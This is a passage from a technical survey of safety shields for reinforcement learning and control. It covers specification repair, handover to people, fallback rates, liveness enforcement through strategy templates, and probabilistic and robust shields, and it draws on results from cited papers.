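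However, the formula for the Selector is true if either option succeeds, and it does not require the first to fail before the robot tries the second. An optimiser that minimises effort may therefore go straight to the second option if that takes less effort. This makes no difference in the battery example, where the first option is a test and not a task, but a designer who wants the robot to try the second option only if the first fails has to add that condition. Planning is also slow. A plan of 25 half-second steps took 97 seconds to compute.

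### Repairing the specification during the run

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* deals with environments that break the designer's assumptions. When its monitor detects this, it pauses the agent and changes the specification as follows:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
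2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the tool builds a new shield.
3. If not, the tool produces a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and this repeats until they are realizable.

The first test case is a mine pump. It must run after high water and stay off after methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they sometimes do, and no action satisfies both rules. The repair removes the assumption and limits the pumping rule to times when there is no methane. Logic alone does not settle which rule to weaken. The researchers chose the pumping rule because they considered running the pump in methane more dangerous than leaving it off during high water.

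The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, where the submarine must never run out of oxygen. Once 48 units are left, oxygen runs out twice as fast as the shield assumes. In the published log of one repair, the method drops two goals for reaching divers and keeps the oxygen rule.

| Test and shield | Deployment reward | Deployment success |
|---|---|---|
| Mine pump, no shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| Mine pump, fixed shield that permits any action when none is allowed | −747 | 0.00 |
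| Mine pump, repair during the run | −765 | 1.00 |
| Mine pump, fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest, fixed shield with the old oxygen model | 0 | 0.00 |
| Seaquest, repair during the run | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest, shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 1.00 |

The fixed pump shield enforces both rules whenever it can, but it lets the agent take any action when they conflict, which was enough to make every deployment run fail. With the adaptive shield, the agent earned about as much reward and had no failures. On Seaquest, the difference between repairing during the run and repairing in advance is within the statistical error of five training runs.

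The success rates need careful interpretation. For the pump, success means following the repaired rules, which the adaptive shield enforces by construction and the fixed shield never received. For Seaquest, success means only that the oxygen never ran out.

A repair also has to come early enough. The paper concludes that the agent's current state always lies in the new winning region. This requires the realizability check to start from that state, because a strategy that works from the beginning of the run doesn't help if the old shield has since let the agent leave the new winning region. In Seaquest, the repair comes early enough. The deepest position is 92 units down and the submarine rises 4 units per step, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps and 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. With 48 units left, the submarine can still surface from any depth. If the faster rate had started at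 40 units, a submarine at the bottom could not have surfaced in time, and only a repair that dropped the oxygen rule could have produced an allowed action.

### Handing over to a person

A person can recognise a transparent obstacle, judge which rule matters least, or approve an action that the shield's model forbids. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic systems, notes that fewer interventions may save money but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety or the task.

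A handover guarantees nothing by itself, and it takes time. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in the three seconds its driver needs to work out what is wrong. The system should therefore reach a state where it can wait safely before it asks for help, which is another reason to put the stop first. It should also tell the person which rules conflict, and keep checking actions against any rules that still apply. Otherwise the person may take the system further from the winning region, as the technician did by opening the tank's valve by hand.

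### Matching the response to the cause

When the set of allowed actions first becomes empty, the system may not know why. If a verified stop or backup is available, using it is the best first response to every cause below, unless the model is wrong in a way that also invalidates the backup.

| Cause of the empty set | Response | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Short candidate list | Add the verified stop; search again with more candidates | The full guarantee, if the search finds an allowed action |
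| Under-approximated set, or tree stricter than the formula | Follow the backup while computing a more precise set | The backup's guarantee, then the full one if the new set is not empty |
| Numerical error | Apply the input with the least slack | The rule up to roughly the size of the error, if the slack stays that small |
| Worst-case model | Take the action most likely to lead back to the winning region | No guarantee until the system is back there |
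| Start outside the winning region, or an earlier action from outside the allowed set | Use a backup that covers the current state; otherwise take the least harmful action | The backup's guarantee, or none |
| Conflict between requirements | Drop the lowest-ranked one; diagnose the conflict later | The remaining requirements, if the system can still guarantee them jointly |
| New rule during the run | Take the least harmful action with respect to the new rule | The old rules, if that action is also allowed under them |
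| Wrong model | Use a backup that doesn't rely on the broken assumption; then repair the specification | The repaired guarantees, under the weaker assumptions |

### Counting fallbacks

A robot that never moves has a perfect collision record. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report how often a system falls back as well as how often it collides. They ran 600 simulated episodes of household-style manipulation tasks for each version of their system:

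| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Full shield, no ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

The two versions without a shield never fall back because nothing triggers a fallback, and they collide more often than either version with the full shield. Adding the full shield to the basic policy cut collisions from 18 to 4 percent, but the robot got stuck more often. Learned ranking seems to reduce fallbacks from 11 to 8 percent, though with 600 episodes per version, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

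At a fallback rate of 8 percent, a robot that performs 50 tasks a day would fall back in about four of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next, since a short pause is much less disruptive than a call to an operator. Zhong and colleagues planned to report how often the robot reaches each of the four steps, but reported only the total. Human interventions also have to be counted separately, because the full system needed them in 12 percent of episodes, which means at least 4 percent of episodes had an intervention without any fallback.

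Developers should also record which rules were in force. A controller that relaxes a constraint whenever it is hard to satisfy can have a record of zero violations of the relaxed version. Its violation rate is comparable with another system's only if the developers also report how often, and by how much, it violated the original specification.

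## Tasks that must eventually be completed

A robot may never need a fallback and still never finish its job. For a task such as "eventually deliver the parcel", the allowed set contains the actions that keep success possible, which usually include waiting. Gao and colleagues use a four-state example to demonstrate their algorithm, and it also illustrates this problem. The formula is $\Diamond\Box o_2$, which requires the fact $o_2$ to stay true from some point on.

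| State | True there | $a_1$ leads to | $a_2$ leads to | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (start) | $o_1$ | $s_2$ or $s_3$ | not defined | $a_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $o_2$ | $s_2$ or $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $a_1$, $a_2$ |
| $s_3$ | $o_3$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $a_1$, $a_2$ |
| $s_4$ | $o_2$ | $s_2$ or $s_4$ | not defined | $a_1$ |

If the agent always takes $a_2$ at $s_2$, it stays in $s_2$ and $s_4$ forever, where $o_2$ is true. It can reach $s_2$ from every state, so it can guarantee the formula from all four. The allowed sets therefore contain every action the model defines, and the enforcer never blocks any of them.

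Suppose the first move leads to $s_3$ and the agent picks $a_2$. This returns it to $s_3$, where the same two actions are allowed. If it picks $a_2$ forever, its set of allowed actions is never empty, but it never satisfies the formula.

This doesn't contradict the recursive-feasibility theorem. A suitable policy exists, and the formula has no "and" that could cause a leak. After a thousand rounds at $s_3$, the allowed set is still non-empty and $a_1$ still leads to $s_2$, which is all that the theorem guarantees. In the run that Gao and colleagues print, the controller waits once at $s_3$ and later returns there from $s_2$. The run satisfies the formula only because the controller eventually settles on $a_2$ at $s_2$.

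Choosing at random among the allowed actions doesn't help either. The agent would eventually leave $s_3$ with probability 1, but it would also keep picking $a_1$ at $s_2$, and each time the environment could send it back to $s_3$.

An agent can also fail to finish even if it never chooses to wait. *LoopSkill* (2026) tested coding agents that had 1,800 seconds to pass a series of strict checks, such as using exact field names and registering task identifiers. The agents finalised no tasks, which the paper attributes to the low probability of passing every check in a row. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 checks, it has only about a 12 percent chance of passing them all. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which checks each step of an AI agent against a contract, guarantees safety but not completion.

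### Why no most permissive strategy exists

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove in *Permissive strategies* that a most permissive strategy, like the table of allowed actions for a safety rule, exists only for games that are essentially safety games. As with the drone's delivery rule, a strategy that permits every finite wait also permits an endless one, even if its choices can depend on the whole history. A game with two states is enough to prove this. The agent can stay in "start" or move to "done", where it remains forever, and the formula is $\Diamond\textit{done}$.

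Suppose a most permissive strategy $\sigma$ exists. For every number $n$, "stay $n$ times, then go" satisfies the formula, so $\sigma$ must permit "stay" after any number of stays. But an enforcer that works step by step permits an infinite run if it permits each step. So $\sigma$ also permits staying forever, which violates the formula, and therefore $\sigma$ does not guarantee it.

The same argument works for any specification that some infinite run violates without leaving the winning region. For any $n$, the agent can follow this run for $n$ steps and then switch to a winning strategy. A strategy that permits all of these behaviors also permits the run that violates the specification.

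The problem gets worse when the agent earns rewards for waiting. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses this two-state game with a reward of 10 for every action at "start" and nothing afterwards. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, going at once earns 10, staying 10 times first earns about 69, and staying 50 times first earns about 99.5. Staying forever would earn 100 but break the rule. No strategy that obeys the rule is optimal, because staying one more time before going always earns more. The paper instead concludes that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory.

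Every remedy therefore has to forbid some acceptable behaviour or give up the guarantee.

### Allowing only progress

The simplest remedy uses the layers $Q_k$ from the reachability computation, where $Q_k$ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of reaching the target within $k$ steps. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest $k$ for which $x$ is in $Q_k$. Outside the target, the enforcer then allows

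$$A_{\text{prog}}(x)=\{u\mid \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq Q_{r(x)-1}\}.$$

The number $r(x)$ is a *progress measure*. It falls by at least one at every step, so the agent reaches the target within $r(x_0)$ steps. Gao and colleagues' simulated vehicle chose its inputs this way to avoid standing still on the road.

In the four-state example, the target is $\{s_2,s_4\}$, where the agent can remain. State $s_3$ is one step away and $s_1$ is two steps away in the worst case. The enforcer allows only $a_1$ at $s_3$, and only $a_2$ at $s_2$ because $a_1$ might lead out of the target. This leaves only one action in every state, so the agent has no choice. In larger models, the agent can usually still choose between equally direct routes, but it can't pause or make a detour.

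A budget is less strict. Suppose the agent may spend at most ten steps in $s_1$ and $s_3$ over the whole run. At $s_3$ it may wait until only one of these steps is left, and then it must take $a_1$. At $s_2$ it may risk $a_1$ as long as the budget covers another visit to $s_3$. With the budget, the requirement is a safety rule again, so it has a most permissive strategy.

Bernet and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They start from a *parity game*, which can encode any LTL formula. Every state has a number, and the agent wins if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. In the four-state example, $s_1$ and $s_3$ would have the number 1, and $s_2$ and $s_4$ the number 2. The method keeps a counter for each odd number and resets it at any state with a smaller even number. A full counter carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd number, as on an odometer. The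 agent loses if the last counter overflows.

If each counter's limit equals how many states have that counter's odd number, the resulting enforcer permits everything that any *memoryless* winning strategy does, where a memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Larger limits permit more delay. But adding counters can make the game exponentially larger.

### Setting a deadline

A deadline also turns the task into a safety rule. With $k$ steps left, the enforcer allows the actions after which the agent can still finish in $k-1$:

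$$A_k(x)=\{u\mid \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq Q_{k-1}\}.$$

At $s_3$ with ten steps left, the agent may wait nine times. The set of allowed actions then contains only $a_1$. Jiang and colleagues' simulated car had to park within 30 seconds, and this deadline prevented endless delay in the same way.

Wen and colleagues measured how the length of the deadline affects the reward an agent can collect. In their experiment, two robots take turns moving on a 3 × 3 grid. The learning robot must avoid the other one and repeatedly return to either of two opposite corners. A counter enforces the deadline by limiting the number of moves between corner visits. The learning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its move leaves the robots diagonal to each other, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its total discounted reward is at most 10.

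| Counter limit | Best discounted reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |
| No counter, memoryless table | 5.74 | 10 s |

Even the strictest deadline yields a much higher reward than the table without one, because the table has no memory. If it allowed any loop that avoided the corners, the robot could follow that loop forever, so the table must forbid all such loops. The counter allows them while time remains. Longer deadlines bring diminishing returns. Extending the deadline from 14 to 20 moves adds 0.16 to the reward but more than triples the learning time.

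A deadline rules out runs that would have finished late, and for some tasks the agent cannot guarantee meeting any deadline. If the only assumption about a door is that it will eventually open, a robot can guarantee that it will eventually go through, but not within any fixed time. Adding a deadline therefore makes the task unrealizable from the start.

### Strategy templates

*Strategy templates* leave the timing open. Instead of listing allowed actions for each step, they state which actions the agent may repeat forever. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, use three sorts of condition:

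- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only finitely often.
- If it visits the states of a *live group* infinitely often, it must take one of the group's actions infinitely often.

For a live group $H$ whose actions start in the states $\mathrm{src}(H)$, the condition is

$$\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{src}(H)\ \rightarrow\ \Box\Diamond H.$$

In the four-state example, making $a_2$ at $s_3$ and $a_1$ at $s_2$ co-live is enough. The agent may wait at $s_3$ any number of times, as long as it eventually stops.

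In an example from Anand and colleagues, the agent can move from state $a$ to $b$, $c$ or $d$. It must visit $c$ or $d$ infinitely often, but from $b$ the opponent can always send it back to $a$. The moves from $a$ to $c$ and $d$ form a live group. If an actuator fault disables the move to $d$, the agent can switch to $c$ without solving the game again.

For a goal that must recur forever, the algorithm works backwards from the goal in layers, much like the progress measure. It groups the moves from each new layer into the earlier ones as a live group. The progress rule forces the agent to take such a move immediately, while the template requires one only if the agent keeps returning to that layer. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as finding a single winning strategy with the standard algorithm.

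Templates for different requirements can be combined by imposing all their conditions. Anand and colleagues tested this on 1,400 games adapted from a synthesis competition. When all requirements were known at the start, their tool was faster than a leading solver in more than 90 percent of cases. When requirements arrived one at a time, its advantage grew as more were added. Conditions from different templates can conflict, so the tool may fail to find a solution that exists, but in these tests it found the full winning region every time.

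Templates still exclude some good strategies. Consider an agent in the four-state example that plays $a_1$ at $s_2$ until the environment first sends it to $s_3$, then returns and plays only $a_2$ at $s_2$. This always satisfies the formula. But if the environment never sends it to $s_3$, the agent plays $a_1$ forever, which the template forbids. The ten-step budget allows this strategy, although it forbids the million waits. Anand and colleagues note that an earlier, more complicated type of template captures every winning strategy, but it takes longer to compute and loses many solutions when requirements are combined. (This is compatible with the impossibility proof, since templates restrict infinite runs and not single steps.)

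*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) extends templates to games with chance, and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends them to games where both players move at once.

### A shield for liveness

No finite run can violate a co-live or live-group condition, so a shield that blocks only violations would never intervene to enforce one. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) solves this by gradually changing the agent's action probabilities. Its post-shield handles every *ω-regular* property, a class that includes all of LTL. It requires information about which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities.

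The agent's policy assigns a probability $\mu(a)$ to each action $a$ in the current state. The shield replaces it with

$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H\end{cases}$$

and leaves other actions unchanged. Here $n_a$ counts how often the agent has taken the co-live action in this state, and $n_H$ counts visits to the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. The *enforcement parameter* $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The shield then sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

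Suppose a policy at $s_3$ waits with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\theta=0.05$. After five waits, the probability of waiting is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After eight waits it is 0.5, and after nine it is zero and stays zero.

For the weaker rule $\Box\Diamond o_2$, moving on from $s_3$ forms a live group instead. After $n$ missed opportunities, the probability of waiting is $0.9/(1+0.1n)$. This never reaches zero, but at $n=170$ it falls to the threshold and the shield removes waiting from the allowed actions. With $\gamma=1$ instead of $0.1$, this happens at $n=17$. The count restarts once the agent moves on. The designer has in effect set a deadline, measured in visits rather than time.

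Anand and colleagues prove that shielded runs starting in the winning region satisfy the property with probability 1, and that every such run satisfies it if the template treats chance as an opponent. They also prove that, for histories of a given length that can still lead to success, small enough $\gamma$ and $\theta$ ensure that the shield lowers the probability of each history by less than any chosen amount. The designer can therefore make the shield interfere as little as they like over any fixed period, but only by postponing the task.

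If the agent can get from every state to every other, a policy that gives each action some positive probability will visit every goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. In practice the visits may be extremely rare, so their frequency is a better measure than this guarantee.

The main experiment used 383 random grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, in which a robot trained only for average reward must also keep returning to a target region. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shield produced far more visits to the target than adding randomness to the policy did, at a similar reward. A higher $\gamma$ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially where the target was far from the rewarding cells. The shield was not compared with the two most similar earlier shields because their tools weren't accessible. In a second test, the shield guided a simulated lunar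 lander to its landing pad. Without the shield, the policy landed safely, but not necessarily on the pad.

### Leaving progress to learning

Many designers enforce only the safety part and train the agent to complete the task. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) does this for satellites that photograph the Earth. The shield must keep the battery above 20 percent and the reaction wheels below 80 percent of their maximum speed. The task is to take an image while the pointing error is below 0.008 radians and the satellite is turning at less than 0.002 radians per second.

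Reed and colleagues derive the reward automatically from the task formula by turning it into an automaton that tracks progress. The agent receives a positive reward when the automaton advances or accepts, and −1 when it enters a state from which the task can't succeed. The automaton restarts after each success, so agents that finish quickly and often earn more reward. Unlike in Wen and colleagues' two-state game, agents gain reward by finishing rather than by waiting.

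Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, learn the allowed set too. For each stage of the task, the automaton supplies conditions that must hold throughout and subgoals that lead to the next stage. One network, $Q^c$, predicts whether the run will stay safe after an action, and another, $Q^r$, estimates how well the action serves the task. The policy is

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a:\,Q^c(s,a)>0} Q^r(s,a).$$

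The method outperformed earlier ones on several continuous control tasks and also worked on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet.

This approach lets the agent choose any action that passes the safety test, but it no longer guarantees that the agent will complete the task. Reed and colleagues' shields offer probabilistic safety guarantees, while Manganaris and colleagues' safety test is only as reliable as the trained network.

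### Succeeding by making the assumption fail

A guarantee of completion often depends on what the environment does, such as whether the door eventually opens. The specification then has the form $A\rightarrow G$, where $A$ is the assumption about the environment and $G$ is the goal. This implication is true whenever $A$ is false, so the agent can satisfy the specification by making $A$ false.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a standard tool doing this. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze three cells wide and two cells high, whose rows are connected only through the middle. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The obstacle might block the middle forever, so the designer assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners.

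The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot blocks the obstacle, instead of the sensible one of waiting for it to pass and then crossing. When the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the robot has no further obligation. If the obstacle doesn't move off at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage, which also makes the assumption fail. The strategy is formally correct, and an enforcer built on the same specification could permit it without the set of allowed actions ever becoming empty.

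Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called *non-conflictingness*, under which the environment must still be able to fulfil its liveness assumptions after every finite history. With this requirement, the synthesised robot waits and crosses as intended. The requirement rules out only strategies that can leave the environment unable to fulfil those assumptions. No temporal formula about single runs can express non-conflictingness, because it concerns what the environment could still do and not only what it does. The synthesis algorithm needs one more level of nested iteration than ordinary GR(1) synthesis but has the same asymptotic complexity. Specification repair deals with the opposite case, in which the environment breaks an assumption by itself.

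*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes related failures in software that coordinates a robot's actions. Each action, such as planning a path, ends by reporting completion or failure. No strategy can finish if an action fails every time, so the designer has to assume something about retries. Suppose the designer assumes that every action, once started, will eventually report completion, even if it fails at first. A controller can then start an action, see it fail once and never try again. The completion never arrives, which breaks the assumption, so the controller no longer has to reach its goal. It still has to obey its safety rules, because the synthesis tool slugs enforces these even if the environment later breaks a liveness assumption.

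Conner and colleagues use two checks. Before synthesis, they test the specification by replacing the system's goal with an impossible one. If the system can still win from some reachable state, it must be making an assumption fail. A warning from this check doesn't stop the process. After synthesis, an auditor searches the strategy for deadlocks, violations of the rules for starting and ending actions, and states from which the goal is unreachable. If it confirms such a defect, the software does not build the controller.

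Conner and colleagues compared several ways of writing the assumptions and goals on six models, including a coffee maker, a warehouse-style robot and a quadcopter. One version assumed fair outcomes for retried actions and tracked which completions were still pending. It produced some strategies that were realizable but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one version, which placed the liveness requirement on the system's goal and did not track pending completions, gave working controllers for all six models under both ways of encoding the actions. Even with that version, they recommend auditing every strategy.

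## Shields for uncertain models and imperfect observation

Most of the guarantees so far treat the environment as an opponent and assume that the enforcer knows the exact state. But a designer may know that a gust of wind is rare, or have only a rough estimate of how rare, and the enforcer may have to infer the state from a blurred camera image. Each of these differences changes which actions belong in the allowed set.

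### When outcomes have probabilities

In cell 4A, the worst-case shield allows the delivery drone no actions. Suppose the wind catches the drone on 3 moves in 100, and that the drone can stay safe once it reaches 4B. Flying north then carries a 3 percent risk of a crash. A shield that accepts risks of up to 5 percent allows the drone to fly north, while one that accepts only 1 percent still allows no actions.

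Let $V(x)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $x$. The risk of an action $u$ is then

$$Q(x,u)=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,V(x').$$

This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An *absolute threshold* $\lambda$ gives the allowed set

$$A_\lambda(x)=\{u\mid Q(x,u)\le\lambda\},$$

which is empty exactly when $V(x)>\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$, it is the worst-case shield again.

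*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead uses a *relative threshold*, partly because an absolute one may restrict the agent too much. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available, which is always allowed. The comparison can use the risks of a violation or, as in the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the chances of avoiding one. This choice can change which actions are allowed, as the following invented numbers for a drone with three actions show.

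| Weather | Risk of north, west, hover | Risk at most 5% | Risk at most twice the lowest | Chance of avoidance at least 0.9 times the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0%, 1%, 8% | north, west | north | north, west, hover |
| Windy | 2%, 3%, 30% | north, west | north, west | north, west |
| Storm | 40%, 45%, 90% | none | north, west | north, west |

Both relative thresholds give the same set in the wind and in the storm, although the lowest risk rises from 2 to 40 percent. An operator who sees only the set gets no sign of danger. The threshold on the ratio of risks is also strictest when the weather is calm, because if one action has no risk, the threshold excludes every action that has any.

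In the storm, the absolute threshold rules out every action. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) call such states *stuck* and treat them as an early warning that the system should stop or return to manual control. Before deployment, designers can also measure how often the system gets stuck.

Some shields combine the two thresholds. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute threshold of 5 percent. If no action meets it, their shield allows the safest action and any other within one percentage point of it. In the storm example, this rule allows only north. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its definitions that some action always meets the threshold, but uses the same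 kind of fallback in practice. With this fallback, the agent always has an allowed action, and the designer can still see when no action met the threshold if every use of the fallback is logged.

### Small risks add up

A 5 percent threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. The shield evaluates an action assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but at the next step the agent may take another 5 percent risk under the same assumption.

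Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, an absolute threshold $\lambda$ keeps the probability of a violation within $n$ steps below or equal to $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. This bound grows quickly:

| Threshold | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

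A simplified version of an example in *Towards Responsible AI* reaches the bound. The agent can take a safe action that ends the task or a risky one that causes a crash with probability 10 percent and otherwise returns it to the same state. An absolute threshold of 10 percent allows the risky action, and so does the requirement of at least 0.9 times the best chance of avoiding a crash. The agent may therefore repeat the risky action indefinitely. If it does, the probability that it has crashed is about 65 percent after ten attempts and approaches 100 percent as the attempts continue.

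The designer could lower the threshold, but keeping the bound below 5 percent over 100 steps requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.05 percent. A shield that strict will more often leave the agent with no allowed action.

Many tools also compute the risk only over a limited number of future steps. In a test by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, the agent chooses one of two roads and must follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes, exactly as often as without a shield. With 100 steps it was never unsafe, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Most of the danger must lie near the end of the road. By the time a shield with a shorter lookahead detects it, the agent can no longer change roads, so no action meets the threshold and the fallback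 lets the agent continue.

### Risk in branches that never happened

To limit the total risk, a shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two optional gambles followed by an unavoidable risk. Each of the three causes a violation with probability 10 percent. The total risk is 10 percent without gambling, 19 percent with one gamble and 27.1 percent with both. If the limit is 20 percent, the shield may allow the second gamble only if the agent declined the first, so a table with one entry per state isn't enough.

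Even a shield that remembers the full history cannot always block every unsafe policy while permitting every safe one. Suppose that a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and that the probability of failure must not exceed 50 percent. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms is certain to fail. When an agent in the left room chooses the fatal door, the history contains no information about what it would have done in the right room. Blocking the choice interferes with a safe policy, but allowing the fatal door in both rooms permits the policy that always fails.

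Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield both guarantees the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged. For a limit of 0, the ordinary table of allowed actions does both.

They then construct shields that give up part of one goal. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all the branches that did not happen. It keeps a running total of the *incurred risk*,

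$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q(x_k,d_k)-V(x_k)\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability and $d_k$ is the agent's choice at that step, which may be a random mix of actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within the limit minus $V(x_0)$, the lowest risk achievable from the start.

For the two gambles, that leaves 10 percentage points. The first gamble adds 9 and the second would add another 8.1, so the shield blocks the second. But in the coin-toss example, the fatal door adds 50 points in either room, which is exactly the amount available, so the shield allows it in both rooms and the total risk is 100 percent.

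A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else, and allows only the safest actions until the agent has been careful enough to offset that assumption. With two gambles, the worst total is 27.1 percent, so the agent must first remove 7.1 percentage points. Declining the first gamble removes 8.1, so the agent may then take the second. But the shield never allows the agent to take the first gamble and decline the second, although this is equally safe. In the coin-toss example, the shield never allows a fatal door.

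The pessimistic shield guarantees that the limit is met. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices so far are consistent with some safe policy.

Between these two are *saturated* shields. A saturated shield guarantees the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking that guarantee. For example, it might allow the fatal door on the left but not the one on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one exactly, so they approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of past choices and add each choice if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, so if the left fatal door comes first, the right one stays blocked.

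An online version starts without a log and adds new choices after each episode. It has to wait until the episode ends because, if it updated the shield immediately, any visit to the left room could unlock the left fatal door and any visit to the right room could unlock the right one. The policy as a whole would then again be certain to fail.

The following results are for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive relative shield allows actions up to a fixed amount riskier than the safest one.

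| Task and limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive relative shield | Online shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone, small grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) | 20.0% (66%) |
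| Drone, large grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The relative shield often allows either every action or almost none. On the large grid it happens to produce fewer violations and allow more freedom than the new shields, but it offers no guarantee. In these tests, the pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the relative shield.

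A memoryless shield, which ignores the history, is smaller and can generalise from less data. On the small drone grid, though, it allowed only 24 percent of choices at the 20 percent limit, compared with 66 percent for the shield that uses the full history. The online shield answered at least 700 queries per second in the reported tests, and the constructed shields needed less than 500 megabytes of memory. These results all assume the designer knows the exact transition probabilities.

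### Robust shields and the violation budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires only bounds on the probabilities. It uses a *robust MDP*, which assigns each state $x$ and action $u$ a set $\mathcal P(x,u)$ of possible distributions over successor states. An adversary picks a distribution from this set at every step, and the shield must keep the probability of a violation within the limit whatever the adversary picks.

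It does this with a *violation budget* $y$, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. Along with each action, the agent submits a plan $v$ that assigns a budget to every possible successor. The shield accepts the pair if

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(x,u)}\ \sum_{x'}P(x')\,v(x')\ \le\ y\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(x')\ge\beta(x')\ \text{for every } x'.$$

Here $\beta(x')$ is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability that the agent can achieve from $x'$ against the adversary. It equals 1 where the rule is already broken. (If the agent chooses at random, the first condition applies to the average over its choices.)

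In the example with two gambles, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first gamble and succeeds, its next budget $v$ must satisfy $0.1\cdot 1+0.9v\le 0.2$, so $v$ is at most 0.111. The second gamble requires a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it, but declining requires only 0.1. If the designer knows only that the first gamble fails with a probability between 5 and 15 percent, the shield must assume the worst case of 15 percent. The condition becomes $0.15+0.85v\le 0.2$, which limits $v$ to 0.059. This is less than the unavoidable risk of 0.1 that remains even if the agent declines the second gamble, so the shield blocks the first gamble too.

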